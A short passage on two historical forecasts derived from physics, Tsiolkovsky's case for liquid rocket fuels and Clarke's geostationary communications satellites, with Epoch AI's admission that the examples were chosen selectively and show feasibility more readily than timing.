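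A rocket needs a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the earth. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to weigh about 12 times as much at launch as it does when empty. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, so the rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuels long before anybody had built a suitable engine.

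The other success is the writer Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites, published about 19 years before engineers carried it out. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. It is visible from everywhere within about 81 degrees of the point beneath it, so three evenly spaced satellites can cover nearly the whole world.

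Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples to make its case, and that a full list of such forecasts might look much worse. Both examples also show that something was possible, which is easier than estimating how long it would take. Clarke expected crews to live on his satellites. The satellites engineers eventually launched ran unattended on transistors, which nobody had invented when he published his plan in 1945. An estimate made that year would have included time to build living quarters and a regular supply service, which the satellites turned out not to need.
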